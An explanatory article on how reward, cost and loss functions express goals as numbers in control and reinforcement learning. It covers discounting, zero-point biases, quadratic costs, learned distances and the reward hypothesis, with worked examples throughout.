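# How reward and cost functions turn goals into numbers in AI systems

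## Feedback, error and return

A reward function gives a number to each step of a system's behavior, where higher is better. A cost function gives a number to a step or an outcome, where lower is better. Engineers and AI researchers write these functions because a machine that learns or plans by feedback needs its goal as a number. A person can follow instructions like "keep the room comfortable" or "write a helpful answer", but a machine can't improve at either task by trial and error until someone supplies a quantity it can calculate and compare.

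### A thermostat

Suppose a thermostat has a target of 20 °C and takes readings of 17, 18.5 and 19.5 °C as a room warms up. The error at each reading is the target minus the temperature, which gives 3, 1.5 and 0.5. The squares of these errors are 9, 2.25 and 0.25, and they sum to 11.5.

The figure 11.5 means little until it is compared with the figure for another way of heating the room. Suppose a stronger heater produces the readings 17, 20 and 22. The errors are 3, 0 and −2, their squares are 9, 0 and 4, and the sum is 13. By this measure the gentler heater did better, even though the stronger one reached 20 °C sooner. A machine that can run or simulate both heaters can choose between them by comparing the two numbers, without needing a concept of comfort.

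The squaring does real work here. If the machine simply added the errors, the gentle heater would total 5 and the strong one 1, because two degrees too warm would cancel two degrees too cold. If it ignored the minus signs instead, both heaters would total 5. Squaring prevents the cancellation and makes one large error weigh more than several small ones, so whoever picks the formula has already decided something about what a good room is. (The same arithmetic, applied to a model's errors on data, gives a common loss function, the number that training reduces.)

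An ordinary household thermostat acts on the current error and never computes the sum of squared errors, which is a way of judging a whole run of such actions. In *Cybernetics*, first published in 1948, the mathematician Norbert Wiener used the house thermostat as an example of a feedback chain with no human link. When the house is colder than the setting, the thermostat opens a damper or increases the flow of fuel oil; when the house is warmer, it cuts them back. Each action affects the next temperature reading, which the thermostat then acts on. Wiener added that a badly designed thermostat can make the temperature oscillate violently. It may heat whenever the room is cold and stop whenever it is warm, which seems right at every step, and still make the house uncomfortable, a fault that shows up in the sum of squared errors.

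### Scores for tasks without a target

Many tasks have no target from which to measure a distance. A chess program cannot subtract its present position from a win. When the game ends, however, a simple rule can score it as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. This score replaces the error, and the program's task is to maximize it. Unlike an error of 3 °C, which shows which way to correct, a score of −1 does not show which move caused the loss.

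Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards, has a small vocabulary for such tasks.

| Term | Meaning | Thermostat | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | the present situation | room temperature | position on the board |
| Action | what the system can do next | heater on or off | a legal move |
| Policy | the rule that picks an action in each state | "on below 20 °C, otherwise off" | a way of choosing moves |
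| Trajectory | one run, from start to end | one evening of readings and switchings | one game |
| Reward | the number for a single step | 1 if the room is near the target, otherwise 0 | 0 until the end, then 1, 0 or −1 |
| Return | the sum of rewards over the run | number of readings near the target | the result of the game |

The thermostat's reward in the table follows *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, which sets a target of 70 °F and gives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of it. So even a task with a target can use a score. But the choice changes the result. With a band of 1 °C around 20 °C, each of the two heaters above earns exactly one point, and the difference between 11.5 and 13 disappears.

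The same policy can produce different trajectories, since somebody may open a window or a chess opponent may play well. Lambert writes the probability of a trajectory as the product of the probabilities of the starting state, each action under the policy, and each new state that follows. Learning can change only the action probabilities, not how fast a room cools. Because trajectories vary, researchers compare policies by expected return, the average return over the trajectories a policy is likely to produce. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, a chess policy that wins six games in ten, draws two and loses two has an expected return of 0.4.

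Designers often count later rewards for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If a run's rewards are 0, 0 and 10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A run with a reward of 8 at the first step and nothing afterwards has a return of 8, so the first run is slightly better. If γ is 0.8, the first run's return is only 6.4, and the second run is better. The discount factor is part of the goal because changing it can change which behavior is best, even when the rewards stay the same.

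Discounting also solves a mathematical problem. In a task with no end, such as heating a house year after year, undiscounted rewards can add up without limit, so two policies of very different quality may both have an infinite return. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 10.

Lambert's other standard example is a pole standing on a moving cart. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle, and the speed at which the pole tips. The only actions are pushing the cart left or right. Each step earns 1 as long as the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays on its track; otherwise the run ends. Without discounting, the return is the number of steps for which the pole stayed up. The reward doesn't specify how to balance the pole. The example also doesn't settle whether every goal can be written as such a sum, as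 the "reward hypothesis" claims.

### How learning uses the number

Learning is a loop in which the system observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Lambert's thermostat starts with an essentially random policy. It switches the heater on and off regardless of the temperature, and the room swings between hot and cold. Some runs score better than others by luck, and the thermostat learns by making the actions from the better runs more likely.

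Suppose that at 18 °C the policy turns the heater on half the time. Over many runs, the average return is 8 when it turns the heater on at that temperature and 3 when it does not. The training procedure then raises the probability of "on" at 18 °C, perhaps to 0.6, and collects new runs with the changed policy. After many such adjustments, the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, although nobody wrote that rule. The system must keep trying actions that look inferior, at least for a while, because only the actions it tries get scores.

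Feedback is harder to use when it arrives late. A chess game may have forty moves on each side and a single score at the end. One widely used remedy is to keep an estimate of the return still to come from every state. Suppose the estimate for the present state is 5. The system takes a step, earns nothing, and lands in a state with an estimate of 8. With γ at 0.9, this implies a value of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for the old state, so the estimate of 5 was too low by 2.2. This difference is an error, as in the thermostat, but here it is the error of a prediction. The procedure then raises the estimate, perhaps halfway, to 6.1. The system can learn from every move in this way without waiting for the end of the game.

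### Origins in cybernetics, psychology and control

The idea that purpose means reducing an error came out of the Second World War. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces it to Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think about systems that act to reduce the difference between their present state and a goal.

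In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow defined purposeful behavior as behavior that aims at a final condition. Negative feedback steers it there, because the remaining "margin of error" controls what the object does next. A target-seeking torpedo fits the definition, but a clock does not, because its movement, however orderly, has no final condition. The paper also describes how feedback fails. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot again by more, and finally miss. The paper identifies the same growing swings in patients with damage to the cerebellum, who spill a glass of water while lifting it to the mouth.

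This definition let engineers talk about purpose in machines without assuming that the machines had minds or that future events caused present ones. But it suits goals where the gap between the current state and the goal can be measured, and it does not explain how a system learns new behavior. Rosenblueth and colleagues expected that learning in any robot of their day would be "quite rudimentary". The definition also does not settle which goal to give the machine, a problem Wiener warned about in 1960.

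Psychologists had meanwhile been studying how behavior changes. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) stated a "law of effect": when an animal responds to the same situation in several ways, the responses closely followed by satisfaction become more likely when the situation recurs, and those closely followed by discomfort become less likely. Greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a greater change. In the vocabulary above, the animal's habits are a policy and satisfaction is the reward. Thorndike defined a satisfying state by the animal's behavior rather than its feelings, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep.

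Thorndike also recognized the problem of delay. He imagined four boxes in which a cat could open the door by turning a button, with the door opening after 1, 5, 50 or 500 seconds. He expected the cat to learn fastest in the one-second box and almost certainly never to learn in the slowest. In 1911 he was already separating the signal that drives learning from the learner's welfare. He observed that what satisfies an animal's need need not be good for it, and gave overeating and alcohol as human examples.

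The mathematics of return over many steps came from the study of planning. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, considered processes in which someone makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the state of a system, and wants the largest return at the end. The obvious method is to list every possible sequence of decisions and compare the results. It soon becomes hopeless: a heater with two settings and 20 readings has 1,048,576 sequences. Bellman's way out was to ask for less. It is enough to know, for each state, what to do next. His principle of optimality holds that, whatever the first decision was, the decisions that remain must be the best ones for the state it led to. In symbols,

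f_N(p) = max over k of f_(N−1)(T_k(p)),

where p is the present state, T_k(p) is the state that decision k leads to, and f_N is the best return obtainable with N decisions left. A planner can solve the last stage first and work backward. With 40 possible temperatures, the heater problem shrinks to 40 × 20 × 2 = 1,600 evaluations.

One of Bellman's examples shows why the best next step may not be the one with the largest immediate reward. An owner has two gold mines and one delicate machine. On each dig, the machine either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold in the chosen mine or breaks down for good and extracts nothing. Suppose the machine has a 0.9 probability of surviving a dig in the first mine, where it would bring up 20 bars, and a 0.6 probability in the second, where it would bring up 50. The second mine has the larger expected immediate yield, 30 bars against 18. But with one dig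 in each mine, starting with the first yields 18 + 0.9 × 30 = 45 bars on average, while starting with the second yields 30 + 0.6 × 18 = 40.8. The safer mine should come first because the machine is then more likely to be working for the second dig. The probability of survival acts here much like a discount factor.

Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *Dynamic Programming and Feedback Control*, then treated feedback control as a multistage decision process, so that one theory covered both the thermostat and the gold mine. The theory usually required a full description of how the system behaves, such as how fast the room warms or how often the machine breaks, which Thorndike's cats did not have. In the late 1980s researchers combined the two traditions, and modern reinforcement learning grew out of that work. Notably, Chris Watkins's 1989 thesis introduced a way to estimate Bellman's best returns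 from trial and error alone.

### Where such numbers are in use

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of the field, covers a wide range of current uses, including controllers that repeatedly plan a few steps ahead, programs that play Go, poker and the video game StarCraft, and the training of language models. One of its diagrams shows an agent (the system that acts) computing its own reward by comparing its state with its goal, as a thermostat does when it subtracts the current temperature from the target.

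In the standard setup that Lambert describes for language models, the state is a user's prompt and the action is the whole response, whatever its length. The response receives one score, the run ends, and there is usually no discounting (γ = 1). The score may come from a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code works. The developer builds this reward and can change it, whereas in classical reinforcement learning the reward was a fixed feature of the environment.

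The amount of such training has grown. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems at length before it answers. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until benchmark gains leveled off. Developers can treat the work of later coding agents, which take many actions in a row, as a longer trajectory with a return over all its steps. Lambert reports that in several recent recipes, developers train a set of specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own domain, and then merge their skills into a single model. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten each.

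## Choosing between a reward and a cost

The thermostat in the first example had a cost, the sum of its squared errors, and the chess program had a reward. Either machine could have had the other kind of number. With a minus sign in front, the thermostat's squared errors become rewards of −9, −2.25 and −0.25. The gentle heater then has a return of −11.5 and the strong one a return of −13, so the heater with the lower cost is also the heater with the higher return. This works for every task. If the reward at each step is minus the cost, then

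expected total reward = −(expected total cost),

and the policy that maximizes the total reward also minimizes the total cost. Discounting makes no difference, because γ multiplies the reward and the cost alike. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, state the identity in its discounted form, and the course notes *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) call the two concepts "trivially equivalent".

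The fields that study such decisions have kept their own words all the same. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, sort out the main ones, roughly like this:

| Field | Score of one step | Score of one run | Score of a policy | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | reward | return | expected return | maximize |
| Planning and control | cost | cost | cost | minimize |
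| Utility theory | – | utility | expected utility | maximize |
| Evolutionary algorithms | – | – | fitness | maximize |

Many subfields call a policy's score an "objective" when its definition includes whether to maximize or minimize it. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) has a longer list of equivalent terms for readers moving between fields. In that list, an action is a control, and the value of a state is the opposite of its cost.

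Rewards and costs differ more in how designers tend to use them than in their mathematics. A control engineer usually assigns a cost of zero to a target state and a positive cost to every other state. A reinforcement learning researcher more often gives points for desired outcomes. These habits produce different zero points and different best possible scores, which affect behavior whether the function is written as a reward or a cost.

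### The zero point

Suppose a robot has to leave a building and can choose between a route of 2 steps and a route of 10. If each step earns −1, the totals are −2 and −10, so the short route has the higher total. If we add 2 to every step, each one earns +1, the totals become +2 and +10, and the long route has the higher total. This change reverses the goal, though a designer might think of it as a friendlier way to write the same task, with points in place of penalties.

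The reversal happens because the robot gets the extra 2 for every step it spends inside and for none after it leaves. Everything after the end of a run counts as zero, usually without anyone having chosen that value. This favors ending the run when ordinary steps earn less than zero and continuing when they earn more.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless if every run has the same length. With 10 steps in each run and no discounting, adding 2 at every step raises every total by 20, so the totals keep the same order. It is also harmless in an endless discounted task, where it adds 2/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) contains a short proof that such a constant raises the value of every state equally, without changing any preference between actions.

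Treating "outside" as a state the robot never leaves makes its task endless. If γ is 0.9 and the reward is −1 for each step inside and 0 for each step outside, the short route has a return of about −1.9 and the long one about −6.5. Adding 2 to the reward for every step, including the steps outside, raises both returns by 20, to 18.1 and 13.5, so the short route still has the higher return.

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. At −5 a step, the routes total −10 and −50, in the same order as before. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem under which both shifting and positive rescaling leave the best policy unchanged in discounted tasks. The theorem is mainly about shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide learning. Multiplying only one part of a reward can change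 which policy is best. For example, multiplying a penalty for energy use changes what the system will give up to save energy.

The zero point has caused faults in imitation learning, where a system learns from an expert's example. In GAIL, a popular method, a second network called a discriminator scores how much each step looks like the expert's, and the reward is calculated from that score. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that one common formula for this reward is always positive and another always negative, while the end of the run counts as zero. In their example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The positive formula gives about 0.3 for the first step, 0.48 for the second, and close to nothing for a step backward. With γ at 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 0.77. A path that steps back once and then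 finishes has a return of about 1.06, so the system does better by departing from the example.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call this survival bias and the opposite fault, ending the run too soon, termination bias. They calculated that, for an idealized discriminator, looping forever earns more reward than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.618, and designers normally set γ close to 1. In their simplest grid-world tests, where only success ends the run, always-negative rewards led the system to the goal even when the discriminator gave the same output for everything. The system succeeded because the bias suited the task, without having imitated anyone. In grids where a run could also end in failure, for example by touching lava, the same rewards led to poor policies.

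A designer can test for the fault with a small task. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) describes one with three states, in which the system can either end the run or keep moving between two of the states until time runs out. One version gives +1 for every step and the other gives −1. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first version and did worse than random behavior in the second. A third implementation succeeded in the second version and failed in the first.

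A similar problem arises when the score is learned from people's comparisons. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that adding a constant to one kind of learned score does not change how well it fits the comparisons, so the data cannot determine the constant. If the system then treats that score as a reward in runs of varying length, finishing can be worthwhile or not depending on this arbitrary constant. One remedy is to include steps after the end of a run in the training data and fix their reward at zero. Many researchers avoid the problem by making all runs equally long.

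Adding a constant to every reward can affect how well training finds the best policy, even when it doesn't change which policy is best. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained programs to defend a simulated network of ten machines in runs of exactly 100 steps. The reward was 1 − c for a step with no compromised machine and −c for any other step, with values of c from −0.5 to 1.5. At first, the shift had a large effect on performance. The training procedure, a standard version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy and an estimate of future return together and limits the combined size of the adjustment. With a shifted reward, the estimate started far from the correct value (at c = 1, this was about −12.5 for a fully compromised network). Correcting the estimate took up most of the permitted adjustment, so the policy hardly improved.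 The researchers then gave the policy and the estimate separate networks and separate limits, and tuned some settings. After these changes, at least 23 of 25 training runs found the best policy at every value of c when the attacker and defender moved in a fixed order.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) describes how shifts also influence exploration. Suppose a learner starts with an estimate of zero for every action. If all rewards are negative, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the untried ones, so it keeps trying new ones. If all rewards are positive, the first action that works looks better than the untried ones, so the learner tends to stay with it.

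### Scores with and without a ceiling

A distance from a target has a best possible value. Once the room is at 20 °C, the squared error is zero, and no controller can improve on that. Points for money earned or parcels delivered have no maximum, so a system that maximizes them can always gain from more. Other rewards do have a maximum, such as the chess score, which can't exceed 1. Switching between a reward and a cost by changing the sign doesn't affect whether the function has a limit. Minus the squared error is a reward with a maximum of zero, and minus the money earned is a cost with no minimum.

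The same machine can be given either a reward function or a cost function. Vernade and colleagues give the example of the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. In reinforcement learning, its usual task is to run as far as possible within a time limit, with no target distance. In control theory, the task would more often be to make the robot's six joints follow a prescribed movement, with zero error as the best result. Their tutorial combines the two approaches, using a learned policy to plan the movement and a tracking controller to carry it out.

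In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) use the word "goal" only when there is a particular value to reach, because improvement alone never counts as finished. They also prove that any reward can be rewritten as minus a squared distance to some hidden goal, plus terms that depend only on the situation or only on the action. But rewriting a reward this way doesn't change any of its values, so an open-ended reward stays open-ended.

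Limiting the reward for each step does not always limit the total reward over a run. Without discounting, a system that earns points for staying near a target, such as one that heats a house year after year, can accumulate points without limit. With a cost function, a thousand steps with zero cost add up to a total cost of zero.

A ceiling also doesn't guarantee that a system will stop working once the job is done. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, with a cost of 0 if the cup is there at the end and 1 if it isn't. The robot is 99 percent likely to have succeeded, so the expected cost is 0.01. Checking with a camera and correcting any mistake reduces this to 0.001, and a second check reduces it to 0.0001. The expected cost never quite reaches zero, so if checking adds no cost of its own, another check is always an improvement. If each check adds 0.002, the first is still worthwhile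 because it saves 0.009, but the second would save only 0.0009, so the robot stops after one.

### The quadratic cost

Control engineers commonly build that price into the function. In their standard quadratic cost, they add the squared distance from the target to the squared size of the correction, multiplied by a weight. Suppose a cart stands at position 10, its target is 0, and a correction u moves it to 10 + u. For a single step the cost is

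(10 + u)² + ru²,

where r is the weight on effort. The cost is lowest where its derivative, 2(10 + u) + 2ru, equals zero, which gives u = −10/(1 + r).

| Weight r | Best correction u | New position | Squared error | Weighted effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | −2 | 8 | 64 | 16 | 80 |

When effort carries no penalty, the cart goes all the way to the target. At r = 4, it covers only a fifth of the distance to the same target. Only the relative weight of the two terms matters, since multiplying both by 10 rescales the whole cost and leaves u unchanged. By choosing r, the designer decides how hard the system corrects, but the task rarely determines the right value.

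Most controllers correct repeatedly. The linear-quadratic regulator, which Vernade and colleagues also explain, adds up error and effort over an endless run, and uses matrices of weights when the state consists of several numbers. For the cart with r = 1, the best first correction grows from −5 to about −6.18, because any remaining error will be penalized again later. The best policy always removes 61.8 percent of the remaining distance, so the cart moves from 10 to 3.82 and then to 1.46.

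This cost also helps engineers prove that the cart will settle at its target. At position 10, the lowest possible remaining cost is 161.8, and after the first step it is 23.6. The drop of 138.2 equals the cost of that step, 100 for the position and 38.2 for the effort. Every step that starts away from the target has a positive cost, so the remaining cost must keep falling as the cart approaches. Control theorists base such proofs on a quantity of this kind, called a Lyapunov function. Finding one is often hard, but here solving the cost problem provides it.

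A penalty on effort still allows a violent correction if the error is large enough. A designer who wants a firm limit on effort needs a separate cost with its own limit.

### Learning the distance to a goal

Computing the cart's distance from its target takes one subtraction. A robot with a camera may have only a picture of the finished job, and comparing pictures pixel by pixel works badly because large objects, such as the robot's own arm, dominate the difference. One solution is a latent world model, in which one network compresses each image into a list of numbers, called its latent, and a second network predicts how the latent will change after each action. A planner uses these predictions to test many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted final latent is closest to that of the goal picture. That distance is the cost, so nobody has to write a separate reward.

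In 2026 several groups found that this distance can mislead the planner. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a model called LeWM on TwoRoom, a simple task in which a dot has to pass through a doorway into another room. The planner succeeded about 91 percent of the time when the goal was 25 steps away and 27 percent of the time at 75 steps. The cost ranked positions well within 12 pixels of the goal. Farther away it stopped rising with distance, and some regions far from the goal had such low costs that the dot got stuck in them.

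In a study by You and colleagues, the shortest path through a network of latents from the training data replaced the straight-line distance, so that the path stayed among situations that actually occur. Success at 75 steps rose to about 95 percent with the same model and planner. On a simulated robot arm, success at the longest distance rose from 81 to 100 percent. Two tasks that involve pushing or moving objects improved by about 15 points, but many attempts at distant goals still failed. The new cost also did better than the straight-line cost when a perfect simulator replaced the learned predictions, so bad predictions can't fully explain the straight-line cost's failures.

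Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, tried a learned cost on the same two rooms. A small network learned to estimate how many steps separate two images, using only recordings of earlier runs. With this estimate as the cost, success on goals 100 steps away rose from 26 to 98 percent of 50 attempts. A second replacement cost, the straight-line distance between positions read out of the latents, reached 88 percent. It measured distance in space more accurately but did not account for the wall. The learned estimate was about 24 percent higher for two points on opposite sides of the wall than for two points equally far apart in the same room.

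The learned cost was also more fragile. On the original developers' version of the model, it reached 34 percent, compared with 70 percent for the position readout and 14 percent for the original distance. Singh attributes this to the network having learned mainly from real images, while the planner used it to score predicted ones, which were less accurate in this version. Extra training on predicted images helped but did not close the gap. All of Singh's results come from one toy environment, though the wider tests by You and colleagues make it unlikely that the basic fault is limited to that environment.

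Other work supports the switch from distance in space to time. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), most planners for TwoRoom did almost equally well at goals 25 steps away once they had a learned estimate of the remaining cost, even though their search methods were very different. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) averages the estimated time to the goal over the last few predicted states, whereas earlier planners used only the final one. There is also a theoretical reason to be careful with ordinary distances. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) shows that the lowest total cost of reaching a goal behaves like a distance that can differ by direction, as the driving distance between two addresses does in a town with one-way streets. Singh's estimate is the same in both directions, so it suits TwoRoom but would not suit tasks where the cost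 depends on the direction of travel.

A learned distance can also serve as a reward. Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2022) used one in *CostNet* to modify the reward of an ordinary trial-and-error learner. In a few small games, the modified learner needed less experience than the same learner without the change.

### Loss functions

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which is easy to confuse with a cost because lower is better for both. A language model is first trained to predict the next word, and the loss for each word is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is 1.39 if that probability was 0.25, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and zero if it was 1.

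| | Reward | Cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets the number | a step of behavior | a step or an outcome | the model's output, usually compared with data |
| Better is | higher | lower | lower |
| What changes to improve it | the policy or the plan | the policy or the plan | the model's parameters |
| Example | 1 for a won game | squared distance from 20 °C | 1.39 for a word given probability 0.25 |

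A low training loss doesn't mean that the model's goal is to have a low loss. The planner in the two rooms calculates its cost as it chooses what to do, and searches for actions that reduce it. A language model doesn't calculate a loss while it writes a sentence. The training program calculated the loss earlier, on existing text, and used the result to change the model's parameters. The model had no way to lower its loss by making the world's text more predictable, and training never favored attempts to do so. A model trained on records of chess games even gets a lower loss by predicting a beginner's blunder when a beginner is playing, although playing that move would make it harder to win. We can use the loss to explain how the model got its parameters, but not to determine whether the trained model pursues any goal.

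In reinforcement learning with neural networks, the training procedure converts the reward into a loss, which can fall even when the reward does not improve. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model with PPO on four mathematics problems that it always failed. Its reward stayed at −0.5, but the loss fell as its answers grew longer. They traced this to the way PPO averages the loss over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. With the settings they analyzed, the total penalty for a wrong answer is roughly the same whatever its length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens has about a tenth of the average loss of one with 1,000. The experiment was small, but their analysis applies to PPO with these settings more generally. Where zero falls on the reward scale therefore matters here too, because negative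 rewards favor longer answers and positive rewards favor shorter ones.

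## Checking that one number can express the goal

A designer who uses a reward or cost function assumes that one number per step, added up over a run, is enough to describe the goal. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, stated this in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that a system receives. It is worth checking whether the hypothesis is true of a given goal before looking for the right numbers, because if it is false, adjusting them won't help.

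### The conditions for a reward to exist

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis fits. They define a goal without numbers, as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is a record of what the system observed and did up to some point. Because chance plays a part, the preferences also cover gambles, such as an even chance of one history or another. One policy is better than another if, from some time onward, the mix of histories it produces is always preferred.

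They prove that a reward for each step can match these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of the axioms come from the theory of rational choice that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

Completeness means that, under the goal, any two options are either equally good or one is better than the other. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies this condition. A judge violates it if they can't say whether a just sentence or a merciful one is better, but don't think the two are equal.

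Transitivity rules out circular preferences. If you prefer tea to coffee and coffee to juice, you must also prefer tea to juice. A kitchen robot with the goal "serve what most of the household prefers" can break this rule even if every member of the household obeys it. Suppose three people rank the drinks, from best to worst, as tea, coffee, juice; coffee, juice, tea; and juice, tea, coffee. Two of the three prefer tea to coffee, two prefer coffee to juice, and two prefer juice to tea.

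Independence concerns gambles that share an outcome. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate. Limits on average risk break this axiom. Suppose a delivery robot must deliver as many parcels as possible while averaging at most 0.1 collisions a day. Its fast route delivers 10 parcels with 0.15 collisions on average, and its slow route delivers 6 with none. The fast route exceeds the limit, so the slow one is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot goes out at all. The fast route then averages 0.075 collisions, which is within the limit. It also averages 5 parcels, while the slow route averages 3. The fast route is now better, although the coin toss affects both routes in the same way.

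Continuity requires a break-even point. If you prefer coffee to tea and tea to nothing, some gamble between coffee and nothing, perhaps with a 70 percent chance of coffee, must be exactly as good as tea. Absolute priorities break this axiom. If a taxi's safety comes strictly before its speed, a fast safe trip is better than a slow safe trip, but any chance of a crash, however small, makes the slow trip better. No probability makes the two equal. (Taken literally, the same priority would keep the taxi in the garage, so designers who say "safety first" often mean a very large weight on safety.)

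The remaining axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is new. For any step and any two histories A and B that could follow it, the difference in value between "this step, then A" and "this step, then B" must be γ times the difference between A and B, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step but not on A or B. For example, if you prefer a concert to an evening at home, half an hour of washing up beforehand makes both evenings worse, but you still prefer the concert, by as much as before or by somewhat less. But you may prefer pizza to salad for dinner, and salad to pizza if you had pizza for lunch. The earlier step reverses the preference, so γ would have to be negative, which violates the axiom. Goals about variety, consistency or keeping promises tend to involve reversals like this.

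When all five axioms hold, the value u of a history follows the rule

u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(the rest),

which is the return from the thermostat and chess examples, except that the discount factor can differ from step to step. The proof is short. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms guarantee that a value u exists and that the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' values. Set the value of an empty history to 0, and let r(step) be the value of a history containing that step alone. Temporal γ-indifference then makes the difference between "the step, then the rest" and "the step, then nothing" equal to γ times the difference between "the rest" and "nothing". This is the rule above.

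Without temporal γ-indifference, a designer can still define a reward as the change in u after each step, but calculating it may require remembering everything that has happened. The extra axiom makes it possible to use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current step.

Bowling and colleagues also describe an algorithm that recovers the numbers from the preferences. If one concert has a value of 10 and two in a row have a value of 19, the second adds 9, so γ is 0.9. They have published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In experiments, people often choose in ways that break von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that a goal is different from the behavior of someone pursuing it. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't settle whether human good as a whole satisfies the axioms.

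### A small goal with no per-step reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues imagined a designer, Alice, who expresses her goal by dividing all the policies in a known environment into acceptable and unacceptable ones. She wants a reward that gives every acceptable policy the same, highest return and every other policy a lower one. They proved that for some environments and some divisions, no Markov reward does this. The result also holds if Alice instead ranks the policies or whole trajectories.

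One of their examples is a robot on a grid that can pick any direction but must always move in that direction. The proof for a smaller goal of the same kind fits in a table. A reception robot alternates between a front door and a back door, regardless of its actions, and greets each visitor in English or French. The goal is to use the same language at both doors. Let e₁ and f₁ be the rewards for English and French at the front door, and e₂ and f₂ the rewards at the back door.

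| Policy | Reward for one greeting at each door | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| English at both | e₁ + e₂ | yes |
| French at both | f₁ + f₂ | yes |
| English in front, French at the back | e₁ + f₂ | no |
| French in front, English at the back | f₁ + e₂ | no |

Both acceptable totals must be higher than both unacceptable ones, so the sum of the acceptable totals must be higher than the sum of the unacceptable ones. But both sums equal e₁ + e₂ + f₁ + f₂, so no such reward exists. Discounting keeps the two sums equal, because it multiplies the front-door rewards by one weight and the back-door rewards by another in all four rows.

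Similar goals cause no trouble. A reward of 1 for each English greeting is enough for "English at both doors". The total is 2 for English at both doors, 0 for French at both, and 1 for each of the two mixed policies. The same reward therefore works for a designer who only wants to avoid French at both doors, provided that the other three policies needn't be equally good. A designer who doesn't mind which language the robot uses can pick one.

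Abel and colleagues also tested how often the problem occurs, using small random environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies had no matching reward. The share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike, though they caution that such trends may depend on the environments they chose. They give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists, but the algorithms require a full description of the environment, which the designer of a large system rarely has.

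The reception robot's goal violates temporal γ-indifference because the better language at the back door, English or French, is whichever one the robot used at the front door. Adding the last language used to the state fixes this. There are then four states instead of two, such as "back door, last greeting in French", and a reward of 1 for repeating the last language and 0 for switching expresses the goal.

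Including past greetings in the state makes the learning problem larger. If the goal depended on the last ten greetings, the robot would have 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 states, and experience in one would not automatically carry over to the others. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on whole histories are a reasonable target for learning. The designer must also know in advance which part of the past matters.

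### Several objectives, risk and values without a ranking

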